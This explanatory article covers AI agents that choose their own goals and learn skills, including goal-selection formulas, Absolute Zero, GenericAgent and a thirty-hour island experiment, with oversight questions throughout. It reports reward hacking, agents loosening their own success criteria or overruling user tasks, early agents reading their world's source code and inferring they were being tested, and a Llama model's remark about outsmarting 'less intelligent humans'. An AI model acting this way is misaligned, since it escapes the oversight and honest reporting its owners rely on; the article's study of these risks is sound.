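# AI agents that choose their own goals and teach themselves skills, and how people can oversee them

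## What agents, goals, rewards and skills are

An AI agent is a system that observes an environment and takes actions in it over many steps. Most agents work on goals that people give them, such as fixing a bug or booking a flight. Some can also choose what to try next, practise it, and keep what they learn. Research on such agents goes back to the early 1990s and draws on reinforcement learning, robotics and developmental psychology. The newest ones run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These agents are difficult to oversee because their designers cannot list beforehand everything the agents will try or become able to do.

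The terms in this section are easier to picture with an example, such as a household robot whose owner says "tidy the kitchen" and leaves the room. Robots roughly like this exist. Shen and Du (2026), in *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, described a robot in a model apartment in Wuhan that responded to a request for breakfast by picking up bread, heating fried chicken in a microwave and serving the meal in under eight minutes. The first hundred of these robots have gone into household testing. Frandino (2026), in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, reported that a San Francisco company is betting that humanoids can work as house cleaners. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, was more reserved about a rival, 1X's NEO robot, which has hands with touch sensors and force control but still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday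 chores.

### The loop of observing, acting and feedback

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook on learning by trial and error, split the world in two. The agent is whatever learns and makes decisions. The environment is everything else. At each step the agent receives some description of the environment's state, $S_t$, and selects an action, $A_t$. One step later the environment returns a number, the reward $R_{t+1}$, along with a new state, and the cycle starts again. A stretch of this looks like

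$$S_0, A_0, R_1, S_1, A_1, R_2, S_2, \dots$$

In the kitchen, the camera images show a plate on the counter, the robot closes its gripper on the plate, and the next images show the plate in the gripper. The steps can vary in length. An action can be as small as setting the voltage on one motor or as large as deciding to do the dishes before the floor.

The robot rarely sees the full state. It cannot see through a cupboard door, and it may have forgotten where it put the sponge. That is why *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a more recent textbook, lists memory among the things an agent may need in real systems.

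Sutton and Barto draw the line between agent and environment closer to the agent than most people would. Their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. A robot's motors and arms therefore count as environment. So does the calculation of its reward, even if it runs on a chip inside the robot's chest, "because it defines the task facing the agent". An agent that could alter that calculation at will could give itself a different task. This rule is harder to apply to agents that set their own goals, because what counts as success depends partly on their choices.

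### Policy and reward

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on the situation it perceives. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) writes it as $\pi(u \mid x)$, meaning how likely the robot is to take action $u$ in state $x$. A policy may be a simple lookup table or an elaborate search.

The reward is a single number per step, and the agent's objective is to make the total as large as possible over the long run. For a job with a natural end at step $T$, that total is the return,

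$$G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T.$$

Designers often add a discount factor so that later rewards count for less than earlier ones. When an action leads to low reward, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that it is more likely to choose some other action in that situation.

Sutton and Barto give the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. It gets +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs out and somebody has to rescue it. Suppose the battery is low, a search would find two cans on average if the battery lasts, and waiting for people to bring cans would yield one. If the battery survives a search with probability $\beta$, searching has an expected immediate reward of $2\beta - 3(1-\beta)$, which is higher than the reward for waiting only if $\beta$ is above 0.8. Raising the penalty from 3 to 30 raises this threshold to about 0.97. A full calculation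 would also count what happens after the search. The designer can thus make the robot more cautious or more reckless by changing the two rewards, without writing a rule about when to search.

The textbook's advice is therefore to reward the result the designer wants, not the method of reaching it. A chess program that earned points for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces even if it lost the game. A kitchen robot that earned a point for every plate it put in the dishwasher might learn to take plates out and put them back in. But tidiness is hard to score, and a designer who can't score it directly will be tempted to score something related, such as the number of plates loaded.

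An agent also has to spend some of its time on actions it has not tried, because it will never find anything better if it only repeats what has worked. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Sutton and Barto's book, describes this as a trade-off between exploration and exploitation, which mathematicians have studied for decades without resolving. The trade-off matters a good deal for safety, because a bad experiment that is harmless in a simulated kitchen may break a glass or do worse damage in a real one.

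Policies can also be learned without reward. Many current robots learn mostly by imitation, from recordings of a person steering a robot through the task. A person whose recorded behaviour is used for training is called a demonstrator. The mathematics is simpler than with reward. Training raises the probability of the recorded action, given what the robot saw and the instruction it had.

### Goals the owner gives, and goals the robot comes up with

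*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a learning agent's goal as a compact representation of a target, together with a function that measures progress towards it. In the kitchen example, the representation might be the sentence "the counter is clear", and the function might compute a score from a camera image.

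"Tidy the kitchen" is the assigned goal. It is vague, and the robot has to work out sub-goals before it can move at all. How this happens is fairly concrete in π0.5, a robot-control model from the company Physical Intelligence that takes in camera images and a written instruction and puts out movements. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, ran it on wheeled robots with arms, in homes that did not appear in the training data. The model first predicts a sub-task in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then predicts the movements for that sub-task. With $o$ for what the robot observes, $\ell$ for the overall instruction, $\hat\ell$ for the sub-task and $a$ for the movements, the model splits the problem like this:

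$$\pi(a, \hat\ell \mid o, \ell) = \pi(a \mid o, \hat\ell)\;\pi(\hat\ell \mid o, \ell).$$

The movements depend on the sub-task and the camera images, not directly on the original instruction, so the arm acts on the chosen sub-task even if it is a poor choice. The robots cleaned kitchens and bedrooms this way for ten to fifteen minutes at a time. Only about 400 hours of the training data came from mobile robots in real homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including other kinds of robot and the web.

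Each of those sub-tasks serves the instruction. Suppose one cupboard is locked. If the dishwasher tablets are inside, opening it is still a sub-goal, though the owner might veto it. But suppose the dishes are away and the counter is clean, and the robot goes back to the cupboard and works at the latch. It does this because its designers built it to favour goals on which it has recently been improving (researchers call this improvement learning progress), "cupboard open" is among the goals it can represent (its goal space), and each attempt has got a little further than the last. Learning to open the cupboard is then a goal that nobody assigned and that tidying the kitchen does not require.

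The two cases look alike to an observer, since the same gripper is pulling at the same latch. One way to tell them apart is to withdraw the instruction. The agent should then drop a sub-goal that served the instruction, but it may continue to pursue a goal it chose itself. People can still be responsible for a goal that nobody assigned, because somebody built the agent's preference for improvement, even if they didn't foresee that it would lead the agent to a lock. The owner also presumably had a reason for locking the cupboard, which the instruction "tidy the kitchen" does not convey.

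In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) argued that an agent that decided everything alone, with no regard for people's needs, would be useless and perhaps dangerous. They proposed a weaker kind of autonomy, in which the agent sets its own goals but people can influence which ones. Their model was guided play, which education research distinguishes from direct instruction and free play. In guided play, a tutor steps into a child's own exploration to make it more fruitful. Similarly, a robot's owner might leave an unfamiliar jar on the counter and let the robot work out how to open it. Sigaud and colleagues considered guided play the most efficient of the three and found no real counterpart to it in the AI research of the time.

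### How a language model becomes an agent

Self-chosen goals are at present easier to find in software than in household robots. A language model alone is unlikely to have them, because it takes in text, puts out text and stops, and it keeps no record of the exchange. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) sums up the step from model to agent as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". The harness is ordinary computer code that assembles the model's input, reads the output, runs whatever tool the output calls for, and feeds the result back in. The model therefore observes and acts in a loop, with text as both the observation and the action.

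In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) show how little it takes to keep such a loop going without a task. They gave off-the-shelf coding assistants, mainly Anthropic's Claude Code, control of a body on a small simulated island. The assistants' tools were six commands, including ones for moving, jumping, picking things up and throwing them. Their observations were text listing the position, shape and colour of every object.

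Coding assistants normally finish a job and wait for the user, so whenever the assistant ended its turn, a program replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." In one long session, the agents grew less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops, so the researchers wiped the session every hour. A folder of files survived each wipe. One file held a running log of events, another held knowledge and techniques, and the agent could add notes and programs of its own. Five minutes before each reset, a message prompted it to update the files. At the start of the next session, the harness gave the model the knowledge file and one-line summaries of the log. Information that outlasts the session in which the agent recorded it is called persistent memory.

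That arrangement includes no reward, and the model's weights (the numbers set by training) never changed, but the agent still has a policy. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) treats a language-model agent's policy as depending on both the model and its context (its prompt and memory). On this account, an agent that edits its own notes changes its policy without a training run that people could inspect.

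A sandbox is an isolated environment whose effects do not reach the outside world. Cloos and colleagues added one around the island after agents in some early runs read the source code that defined their world. Some agents also came across other runs in progress and began to interact with them. Others worked out from the names of nearby folders that they were the subjects of an experiment, and started writing notes about what it was testing. The finished sandbox gave each agent its own view of the file system and no network connection except to the island. A robot practicing in an occupied home has no comparable sandbox, because it moves real objects.

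### Where a skill sits

Colas and colleagues define a skill as a goal together with a policy for reaching it. More loosely, a skill is a reusable way of achieving a kind of goal. If the robot learns to open the cupboard, the skill could take several forms. Further training could build it into the weights. It could be a line in a memory file ("lift the handle, then pull") or a short program that the robot saves and runs again. A collection of such programs is a skill library. The skill could also be a change of workflow, such as checking the latch before giving up on a door.

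Gao and colleagues use almost the same list of parts (model, memory, tools and workflow) to define a self-evolving agent, which changes any of them based on its own experience in order to do better later. Which part the agent changes matters to whoever supervises it, because an owner can read a line in a file and delete it, but nobody can do that with a few million altered weights.

### A short history

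Cloos and colleagues trace the idea of an agent that directs its own learning to 1991, when Jürgen Schmidhuber described "curious" control systems. Researchers in this line of work reward an agent for its own prediction errors, or for getting better at predicting. A reward that comes from the agent's own learning or surprise, rather than from success at a task, is called an intrinsic motivation.

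Developmental roboticists, who model how children learn, took up the idea in the 2000s. Their robots learned to walk, handle soft objects and use one tool to reach another. A curious agent can learn by seeking surprises without having any goals, but many of the newer robots set their own goals and practised reaching them. Colas and colleagues reviewed how this work merged with deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks. They proposed calling agents that generate and pursue their own goals "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "goal".

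Other groups worked on giving agents new problems, as POET did in 2019 and XLand in 2021 by continually widening the range of environments agents trained in. This work was part of a search for open-ended systems, which keep producing things that an observer finds new and instructive. In 2023 Voyager, a language-model agent, explored the game Minecraft and saved the programs that worked so it could reuse them.

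By 2025 there was enough research on self-evolving agents for Gao and colleagues to survey it. They called full autonomy an aspiration, not yet the norm. In the island experiment of October 2026, agents ran for thirty hours without being given a task.

### What an owner would need to know

Suppose a household robot teaches itself to open a locked cupboard while its owner is out, though nobody had mentioned the lock. Why the robot chose to work on the lock is a separate question from what it can now do. A technique that works on one latch may also work on the medicine cabinet, so a robot that chooses only harmless projects can still learn a dangerous skill from one of them. A third question is who can oversee the robot. Oversight is the ability to notice the practice while it is happening, stop it and, if necessary, undo what the robot has learned. An owner who is away has little oversight.

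## What it means for an agent to choose its own goals

If a robot finishes cleaning the kitchen and then returns to a locked cupboard, it has picked a goal that its owner never gave it. How much it decided for itself depends on which choices its designers left to it. They may have listed every goal it can pursue and let it choose only the order in which to practise them. Or they may have let it write new goals in words, or even decide what counts as success.

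Researchers use the word "autotelic" for several of these arrangements. Colas and colleagues reserve it for agents that generate both their goals and their learning signals, which excludes an agent that only learns to reach goals supplied from outside. *HERAKLES* (2025), which presents a method for learning goals of growing complexity, uses the word more loosely for agents that can "select, generate, or discover goals". Selecting a goal from a list is much less demanding than generating one, so an owner can't learn much about an agent from the label alone.

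### Four degrees of choice

The smallest choice an agent can make is how to break up an assigned task, as the kitchen robot does when it turns "tidy the kitchen" into "pick up the plate". *HERAKLES* treats some goals as made up of others, so putting a plate in the dishwasher includes grasping and carrying it. A component such as grasping can also become a self-chosen goal if the robot practises it when no task requires it.

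An agent has more freedom if it selects goals from a space its designers defined. The space can be a list of sentences or a continuous range, such as every position a robot's gripper could reach. The agent decides which goals to practise and for how long, but it cannot choose a goal outside the space. If the space is a list, a designer can remove a goal such as "open the locked cupboard" by deleting it.

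An agent that can express goals in language or code can invent ones that nobody listed in advance. A robot might come up with "sort the spice jars by how often the owner uses them". Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, built an agent that reads the user's input and then writes its own task. The agent proposes a task if the user gives none, and it may refine, modify or replace a task the user does give, so its freedom to invent goals can extend to overruling the user. Invented goals also need a way to check whether the agent has achieved them. A goal in code can come with a test that a computer runs, but a person or a system has to judge whether the spice jars are in the right order.

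An agent has the most freedom when it can revise what counts as success. One of the agents that Cloos and colleagues left on a simulated island had recorded a "50-cycle juggling marathon". It later checked the timings and found that the cycles were too short for real catches, because it had been grabbing the cube again before the cube flew anywhere. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter criteria. This agent changed its definition of juggling to make the goal harder, but an agent with the same freedom could make its goals easier. A robot that redefined "tidy" as "nothing on the floor" would finish early and report a success, and an owner who didn't know about the new definition couldn't rely on the robot's success rate.

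These freedoms don't always come as a package. An agent may invent all its tasks and have no say over how they are scored.

### Reward hacking, mislearned goals and play

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, as when the kitchen robot unloads plates in order to load them again. The robot is still maximising the score its designers gave it, so it has not chosen a new goal. The flaw is in how they defined the score. An agent that revises its own success criteria, by contrast, changes how the score is defined. The two problems can overlap, because an agent rewarded for succeeding at its own goals has an incentive to set easy standards.

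An agent can also end up with a goal that neither it nor anyone else selected. Suppose a robot is trained on data from kitchens where the dirty plates are always to the left of the sink. It may learn to clear whatever is on the left, and in a new home where clean plates are on the left, it will load them into the dishwasher. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. An agent that selects its goals explicitly can log them for a supervisor, but a mislearned goal only becomes visible when conditions change and the agent does something odd.

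In the philosophy of play, Bernard Suits defined play in 1977 as an autotelic activity, one that the player engages in for its own sake. Stephen Schmid objected that the concept was too unclear to define anything, and proposed defining play by the player's intrinsic reasons instead. Reimer, in *Play as an Autotelic Activity*, defends Suits by trying to clarify the concept. Part of the difficulty, according to Reimer, is explaining how someone can do something for its own sake and also for "further" intrinsic reasons, which seems to happen often.

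The AI sense doesn't depend on how that dispute turns out. A robot that works on a latch because its success rate is rising has set its own goal, but the practice serves the further purpose of making it competent at many things. A chess player who enters a tournament at a friend's request pursues a goal set by the rules, checkmate, but may still be playing for the sake of playing. Sigaud and colleagues use the AI sense when they equate autonomy with autotelicity. Cloos and colleagues use the philosophical sense when they call their agents' activities autotelic, and they leave open whether the agents enjoy anything.

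### How an autotelic learner picks its next goal

The mechanics are easiest to follow where the designers supply the goals and the agent selects among them. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, trained a small language model in a text world called Little-Zoo, where it could pick up objects, grow plants and raise animals. A goal there is an instruction combined with a set of objects, for example "grow lion" in a scene that contains particular items. Many combinations are impossible. Without water there are no plants, and without plants the agent can't get as far as a lion. The learner repeats the following cycle:

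1. It samples a goal from the goal space.
2. It attempts the goal within a fixed number of steps.
3. A scoring function returns 1 if the agent reached the goal and 0 if it did not.
4. The learner uses the result to adjust its policy, and also to update its estimate of how often it succeeds at this goal and at similar ones.
5. It works out on which goals its success rate has been changing, and samples again.

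What the learner would ideally know is how much it stands to improve if it practises goal $g$ for another $k$ attempts. It can't know that without doing the practice, so Gaven and colleagues, like most researchers before them, use recent progress as a substitute. Let $C_t(g)$ be the estimated chance of success at present and $C_{t-N}(g)$ the estimate from $N$ updates earlier. Absolute learning progress is then

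$$\mathrm{ALP}_t(g) = \left| C_t(g) - C_{t-N}(g) \right|.$$

The learner makes a share $\varepsilon$ of its choices at random and the rest in proportion to progress. With $n$ goals, the probability of choosing goal $g$ is

$$P(g) = \frac{\varepsilon}{n} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{\mathrm{ALP}_t(g)}{\sum_{h}\mathrm{ALP}_t(h)}.$$

Gaven and colleagues started with $\varepsilon = 1$, when the agent knew nothing about its own abilities, and lowered it to 0.2.

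Suppose the kitchen robot has three goals and $\varepsilon$ has reached 0.2:

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Present success rate | Progress | Chance of being next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the cupboard | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 82% |
| Load a plate | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 12% |
| Reach the top shelf | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7% |

Progress adds up to 0.32. The cupboard accounts for 0.30 of that, or about 94%, so its probability is $0.2/3 + 0.8 \times 0.9375 \approx 0.817$. The plate comes to $0.2/3 + 0.8 \times 0.0625 \approx 0.117$, and the shelf has only its random share of $0.2/3 \approx 0.067$. (The percentages in the table add up to 101 because of rounding.)

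So the robot spends about four in five attempts on the cupboard its owner locked. It largely ignores the plates, the useful job, because it is already good at them and the formula doesn't account for what the owner wants.

Suppose that in the next period the cupboard goes from 0.50 to 0.56, while the neglected plates fall from 0.92 to 0.80. The progress figures are now 0.06 and 0.12, because the formula takes the absolute value of each change. The robot chooses plates 60% of the time and the cupboard 33%. The formula uses absolute progress so that the robot returns to skills it is losing. If it counted only improvement, the robot would keep forgetting how to load plates until it happened to choose them at random.

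Random choices also keep the robot trying goals that look hopeless. Its success rate for the top shelf is zero either because its arm is too short or because it hasn't yet found the right approach, and the estimate is the same in both cases. But random choices can waste many attempts. In Little-Zoo, 80% of the 25,000 goals in the main experiment were impossible, so with $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, random choice alone would send about 16% of all attempts to them.

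Progress has advantages over simpler signals. An agent that seeks novelty may get stuck watching something unpredictable that it can't control, and one that seeks moderate difficulty can keep practising a goal forever after it has stopped improving. But progress is hard to measure. Suppose the robot succeeds at a goal half the time, never gets better, and estimates each success rate from ten attempts. Chance alone will make the two estimates differ by about 0.18 on average, which would look like far more progress than the plates show in the example above.

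Gaven and colleagues reduced this problem by having the language model estimate its success rates from the meaning of the goal, so that practice on one plant also informed the estimate for another. After 500,000 episodes, their agent succeeded at least 90% of the time in every category of achievable goal. No other method did so without human help. The agent learned even faster when experts sorted the goals into families, mainly because they put all the impossible goals in one family, which the agent could quickly dismiss.

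### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write its own tasks. Each task is a Python puzzle with a program, an input and an output, one of which is missing. The model must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples and a short hint. The same model proposes and solves the puzzles, and training adjusts it in both roles.

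Python runs each proposed program to check that it works, rejects programs that use certain risky packages, and runs the program twice to make sure the result is the same. The output becomes the answer key, so no human has to write one. The solver scores 1 for a correct solution and less for a wrong one. The researchers started the process with a single example, a function that returns its input.

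The proposer's reward depends on how the solver does. The solver tries a puzzle $n$ times, and $\bar r$ is the fraction of attempts that succeed:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1,\\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A puzzle that the solver always or never gets right therefore earns nothing. Among the rest, the formula gives the highest reward to puzzles the solver rarely gets right, although Zhao and colleagues say that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most. With eight attempts, a puzzle solved four times earns 0.5, one solved once earns 0.875, and one never solved earns zero.

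Luck softens this edge. If the solver has an independent probability $p$ of success on each attempt, the proposer's average reward is

$$(1-p) - (1-p)^n,$$

where the second term is the chance that every attempt fails. For eight attempts this is highest at $p \approx 0.26$, and for sixteen at $p \approx 0.17$. The reward therefore favours puzzles that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time or less, which is harder than "moderate" suggests.

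This signal has a similar aim to learning progress, but it measures how well the model does now rather than whether it is improving. A yes-or-no puzzle that is far too hard for the model could earn around 0.5 indefinitely, because guessing works half the time, even though learning progress on it would be close to zero. Requiring programs to give the same result twice removes puzzles with random answers, but not puzzles that reward guessing.

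The method worked well by the standards of small models in 2025. A seven-billion-parameter coding model raised its score on a set of mathematics tests from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on its own programming puzzles. It's less clear how much of the gain came from learning to choose puzzles. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver in a general-purpose model of the same size, and had an untrained proposer follow its prompt, the overall score was 45.4, against 46.8 for the full method. Removing the past puzzles that the proposer saw as examples lowered the score more, to 43.8. Most of the benefit seems to have come from a steady supply of varied, checkable practice, and rather little from rewarding the proposer for good choices.

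A side experiment shows how easily a proposer can meet a requirement without achieving its purpose. Zhao and colleagues asked the model to build new puzzles out of its earlier ones, hoping the puzzles would get progressively harder. The model often wrote a program that just returned the result of the old one. The program was valid and used the earlier puzzle, but it was no harder. The researchers saw no significant gain from this method and left it out.

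They also reported what they called an "uh-oh moment". At step 132 of training with this method, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was working out what puzzle to propose. It wrote that it should design an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted" function, and that the aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues saw several worrying passages like this from the Llama model and concluded that the method still needs oversight.

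How alarming this is depends on what the model was told to do. The prompt described the task as an I.Q. test and called for a puzzle that required deep reasoning, which a test subject would attempt. The model's reward rose as the solver failed more often, provided the solver succeeded at least once, so the model was more or less assigned to outsmart somebody. The model added the remark about less intelligent humans itself, but a sentence like that could come from the tone of the text it was producing and is weak evidence of a lasting aim. Other researchers have since measured the safety of models trained this way, and their results are a better guide than a single passage.

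### Asking a model what is interesting or useful

An agent that chooses tasks only by how much progress it makes on them could move endlessly from one pointless task to another, such as from stacking spoons in the dark to stacking forks in the dark. OMNI, a method from 2023, addresses this by using a language model to rate which tasks are interesting, given what the agent can already do. It combines these ratings with learning progress, so that the agent practises learnable tasks that the model rates as interesting. The idea is that a model trained on human writing has learned something about what people find interesting. Cloos and colleagues list several later systems in which language models write the training problems and an explicit filter, such as interestingness or an automatic check, determines which ones to keep.

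This moves a difficult judgement from the designer's formula to the language model. The model's judgement may well be better, but it's harder to inspect, since nobody can tell from the weights why the model rates one task as more interesting than another, and a small change in the prompt might change the rating.

GenericAgent, which researchers from Fudan University and a Shenzhen company built in 2026, combines a formula with a model's opinion. It works on a user's computer and can look for things to learn when the user has given it nothing to do. It keeps a "skill tree", which is a catalogue of its skills by category with a count of how often it has used each one. When it has no list of pending tasks, it scores candidates like this:

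$$S = 0.3B + 0.2D + 0.3U + 0.2I.$$

$B$ is breadth, which is high for categories with few skills. $D$ is depth, which is high for skills the agent uses often. The agent calculates both from the tree. The language model itself scores usefulness, $U$, and innovation, $I$, out of ten.

Suppose the average category has four skills. One candidate is a new skill in a category that has only one. The formula for breadth is $10 \times \max(0,\, 1 - \text{skills in category}/(\text{average}+1))$, which gives 8. Depth is zero because the agent has never used the skill. If the model gives it 6 for usefulness and 8 for innovation, the total is 5.8. The other candidate is an improvement to the agent's most-used skill, which it has used 19 times, in a category of seven. Breadth is zero and depth is $10 \times 19/20 = 9.5$. With 8 for usefulness and 2 for innovation, the total is 4.7. GenericAgent would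 choose the new skill, even though the improvement has the higher usefulness score. If the designers had swapped the weights for breadth and depth, the new skill would score 5.0 and the improvement 5.65, so the agent would choose the improvement.

The weights also change with experience. If a task scored above 8 but the agent used the result fewer than three times in the next 30 days, the weight of whichever factor contributed most to the score falls by a tenth. If a task scored below 5 and the agent used the result more than five times, the weight rises by a tenth. GenericAgent therefore revises its own standard for a good goal in a limited way, though by a rule its designers wrote. They don't yet have enough long-term data to know whether the revisions help.

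### If designers wrote the selector

These agents choose their goals using formulas that people designed. Gaven and colleagues wrote the rule that favours progress, and GenericAgent's designers picked the weights. As the example shows, a different pair of weights would have led the agent to choose a different task.

In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) give this objection a philosophical basis. They argue that agents built on language models have no intrinsic motivation and respond only to external inputs. Such an agent can partly choose its next action, but it follows a programmed routine and cannot refuse to respond. They call the intrinsic motivation of reinforcement learning an "approximate, synthetic version" of the real thing, because the agent gets a bonus for behaviour its designers consider desirable, such as exploring new areas. A person with intrinsic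 motivation is interested in the task itself, or changes it until it becomes enjoyable. Franceschelli and Musolesi also argue that intentions require consciousness, which they believe current AI lacks.

Nachkov and colleagues accept that no agent is absolutely open-ended and that its goals always depend on its implementation or its prompt. They are interested in an agent "bounded at the implementation level" whose higher-level behaviour "appears unbounded", so that it appears to be choosing its own goals. This is a modest claim about appearances, and their own agent did little to support it. When left to invent tasks, it kept producing calculators, prime-number checkers and other stock programming exercises.

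Designers can write a rule for selecting goals without knowing which goals it will select. The programmers of a strong chess engine wrote its search procedure, but they can't say what it will play in a new position without running it, and it would be strange to say that they chose the move. Similarly, Gaven and colleagues fixed the rule for selecting goals in Little-Zoo, but each new goal depended on thousands of earlier attempts, so they didn't choose the goals one by one.

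A more useful test of choice than unpredictability is whether the agent's selection depends on what it has learned, so that a different history would have led it to a different goal. The kitchen robot passes, because it would have left the cupboard alone if it had made no progress there. A robot that works through a shuffled list fails, however unpredictable the order. The 20% of picks that the kitchen robot makes at random are the least predictable part of its behaviour and the part that least resembles a choice. An engineer can run this test by changing the stored success rates and seeing whether the next goal changes. The test doesn't measure consciousness or enjoyment, so it doesn't affect Franceschelli and Musolesi's point about those.

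The objection also gets weaker as agents take over more of the work. It is strongest for an agent that picks from a list by a fixed formula. In GenericAgent, a language model rates usefulness and innovation, which together carry half the initial weight in the score, so the designers wrote the formula but not the judgements that go into it. In *Absolute Zero*, the model also writes the tasks, and training keeps changing the model.

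Designers can rewrite the selector to the extent that they wrote it, which helps with oversight. Sigaud and colleagues write that people can influence how an autotelic agent represents goals and how it samples them, without dictating the goals themselves. An owner could remove locked cupboards from the robot's goal space, or leave them in and make the robot less likely to pick them. Both measures are less dependable if the agent can invent new goals in language, because a goal such as "see what is behind the small white door" may get past a ban on cupboards. If the agent can also revise what counts as success, the owner can no longer rely on its scores to tell what it has been practising. Franceschelli and Musolesi deny that present agents have motives of their own, but they warn that an agent with genuine intrinsic motivation might prefer tasks that are useless to people, and might escape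 human control.

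## What language-model agents do when nobody sets a task

Since 2025, several groups have tested what language-model agents do without a task. Some agents kept repeating the same actions. Others spent thirty hours building, climbing and playing sports they had made up, and got better at things nobody had asked them to learn. Robots that favour learning progress practise because people programmed them to, but an ordinary language model has no such rule. Its training mostly teaches it to do what a user asks, so it is reasonable to expect that without a user it would stop, ask for instructions or repeat the same actions.

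### Thirty hours on an island

The fullest record comes from the simulated island, where Cloos and colleagues left thirteen copies of the same agent, each alone, for thirty hours. Each copy was Claude Opus 4.7 running in Anthropic's coding assistant, and it received no score. The island had platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Its highest point, a narrow column called the Spire, was too high to reach with a simple jump. Every hour the island reset, which erased anything the agent had built but left its notes intact.

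The agents stacked towers, climbed, laid patterns on the ground, made up games and tested the physics. Eight of the thirteen reached the Spire, the earliest in hour 2 and the latest in hour 30. Four built a column of ten blocks or more. One agent spent most of an hour spelling its name in cubes. It later set the ring on a ledge as a basketball hoop and bowled the rock at cubes arranged as pins. After accidentally throwing the ring into the ocean, it built a heart out of cubes as a memorial. Some agents also rested between projects, answering the automatic "please continue" message with a full stop and doing nothing else.

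All thirteen agents started from identical conditions, but their histories diverged. Agent 12 never got onto a platform. In each of twenty-five consecutive hours, it laid out a figure on the ground, such as a butterfly, an hourglass or a sailboat. At the start of a session, it looked through its list of earlier figures and picked something that wasn't on it. It was choosing in the sense that a different list would have led to a different figure.

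### What the agents learned

After the thirty hours, the researchers assigned each agent four goals, with one hour and a fresh island for each goal. They assigned the same goals to thirteen agents with blank notes. Both groups used the same model weights, so any difference had to come from the notes.

| Assigned goal | Agents with 30 hours of notes | Agents with blank notes |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 (62%) built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 (15%) built more than two; the best built 6 |
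| Get objects onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing a platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar scores | Similar scores |

The twelve cubes in the first task are only enough for two towers. To build a third, an agent has to know that throwing the rock hard enough produces new cubes. The researchers had hidden this mechanism to see whether any agent would find it, and almost all of the thirteen did. If the notes had made no difference, chance would produce a gap as wide as 8 against 2 in about 4% of such experiments. This is decent evidence from small groups that the notes mattered, and the Spire results also suggest that they did.

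The comparison is between thirty hours of experience and none, so it doesn't show that free play teaches more than thirty hours of assigned practice would. The test goals also resemble the activities available on the island, such as stacking and throwing things, and an agent that has spent a day doing these should be good at them.

To find out which notes mattered, Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of a single technique from an agent's files and ran the goals again. Without its notes on the rock, agent 2 went from six towers to two on average, and its scores on the other three goals did not change. Agent 1 had learned to jump before throwing. Without its notes on this, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire. But it got more objects onto the Spire in the separate task that measured this, apparently because it went back to carrying them up and placing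 them, which is slower but more reliable. Each test used one selected agent and repeated the run five times. The tests are good evidence that a particular note caused a particular skill, but little evidence of how often notes do so in general.

Notes could also make agents perform worse. Two of the experienced agents built no tower taller than four blocks, which was lower than the worst result among the beginners. Agent 7, one of the weakest tower builders in its group, had written in its notes that placing blocks by hand was unreliable and that towers had to be built by throwing. When the researchers deleted this belief, its towers got significantly taller. Agent 12 had recorded as "verified" that a jump lifts the body by about two centimetres, and added that climbing was "a dead end" and not worth the time, although other agents routinely climbed by jumping.

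This kind of error is worse for an agent that sets its own goals than for one that follows orders. A user who asks for something on a high ledge makes the agent try jumping again, which may expose the mistake. Nobody gave Agent 12 tasks, and because it believed climbing was impossible, it never set the goals that would have corrected that belief. It did not climb in the later tests either.

### The throw the designers did not know about

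The best-documented discovery began in agent 1's sixth hour. The agent had measured that a straight upward throw from the ground reached a height of 19.55 units. It then threw a block mid-jump, expecting about 26 units, and the block reached 32.24. The agent wrote that it didn't fully understand the gap.

A block released during a jump starts higher, which would explain some of the extra height but not all. The agent also considered that the block might inherit the body's upward speed. It realized that a throw on the way down would distinguish the two explanations. If only the release height mattered, the block should still go higher than one thrown from the ground, but if it inherited the body's speed, the downward motion would reduce its height. The agent predicted a lower peak before trying the throw, and the block reached 16.27, below the peak of the ground throw.

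The simulator's code agrees with the agent. For a throw at speed $s$ (limited to between 0 and 10) in direction $\hat d$, with $\hat y$ pointing up, the block leaves with velocity

$$\vec v_{\text{block}} = s\,\hat d + 6\,\hat y + 0.35\,\vec v_{\text{body}}.$$

The last term is the inherited part. The agent identified it without working out the 0.35. In the next hour, it found that throwing early in the jump, when the body rises fastest, gives the most height.

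Cloos and colleagues did not know their world allowed this. They had described the world in general terms and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 write the code, and GPT-5.5 added the inherited-speed term unprompted. The researchers could have discovered this by reading the code. Six of the thirteen agents found it and tested it properly. None of the 26 agents running on the smaller models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did. However, those runs lasted only ten hours, and only three of the Opus agents had found it by then.

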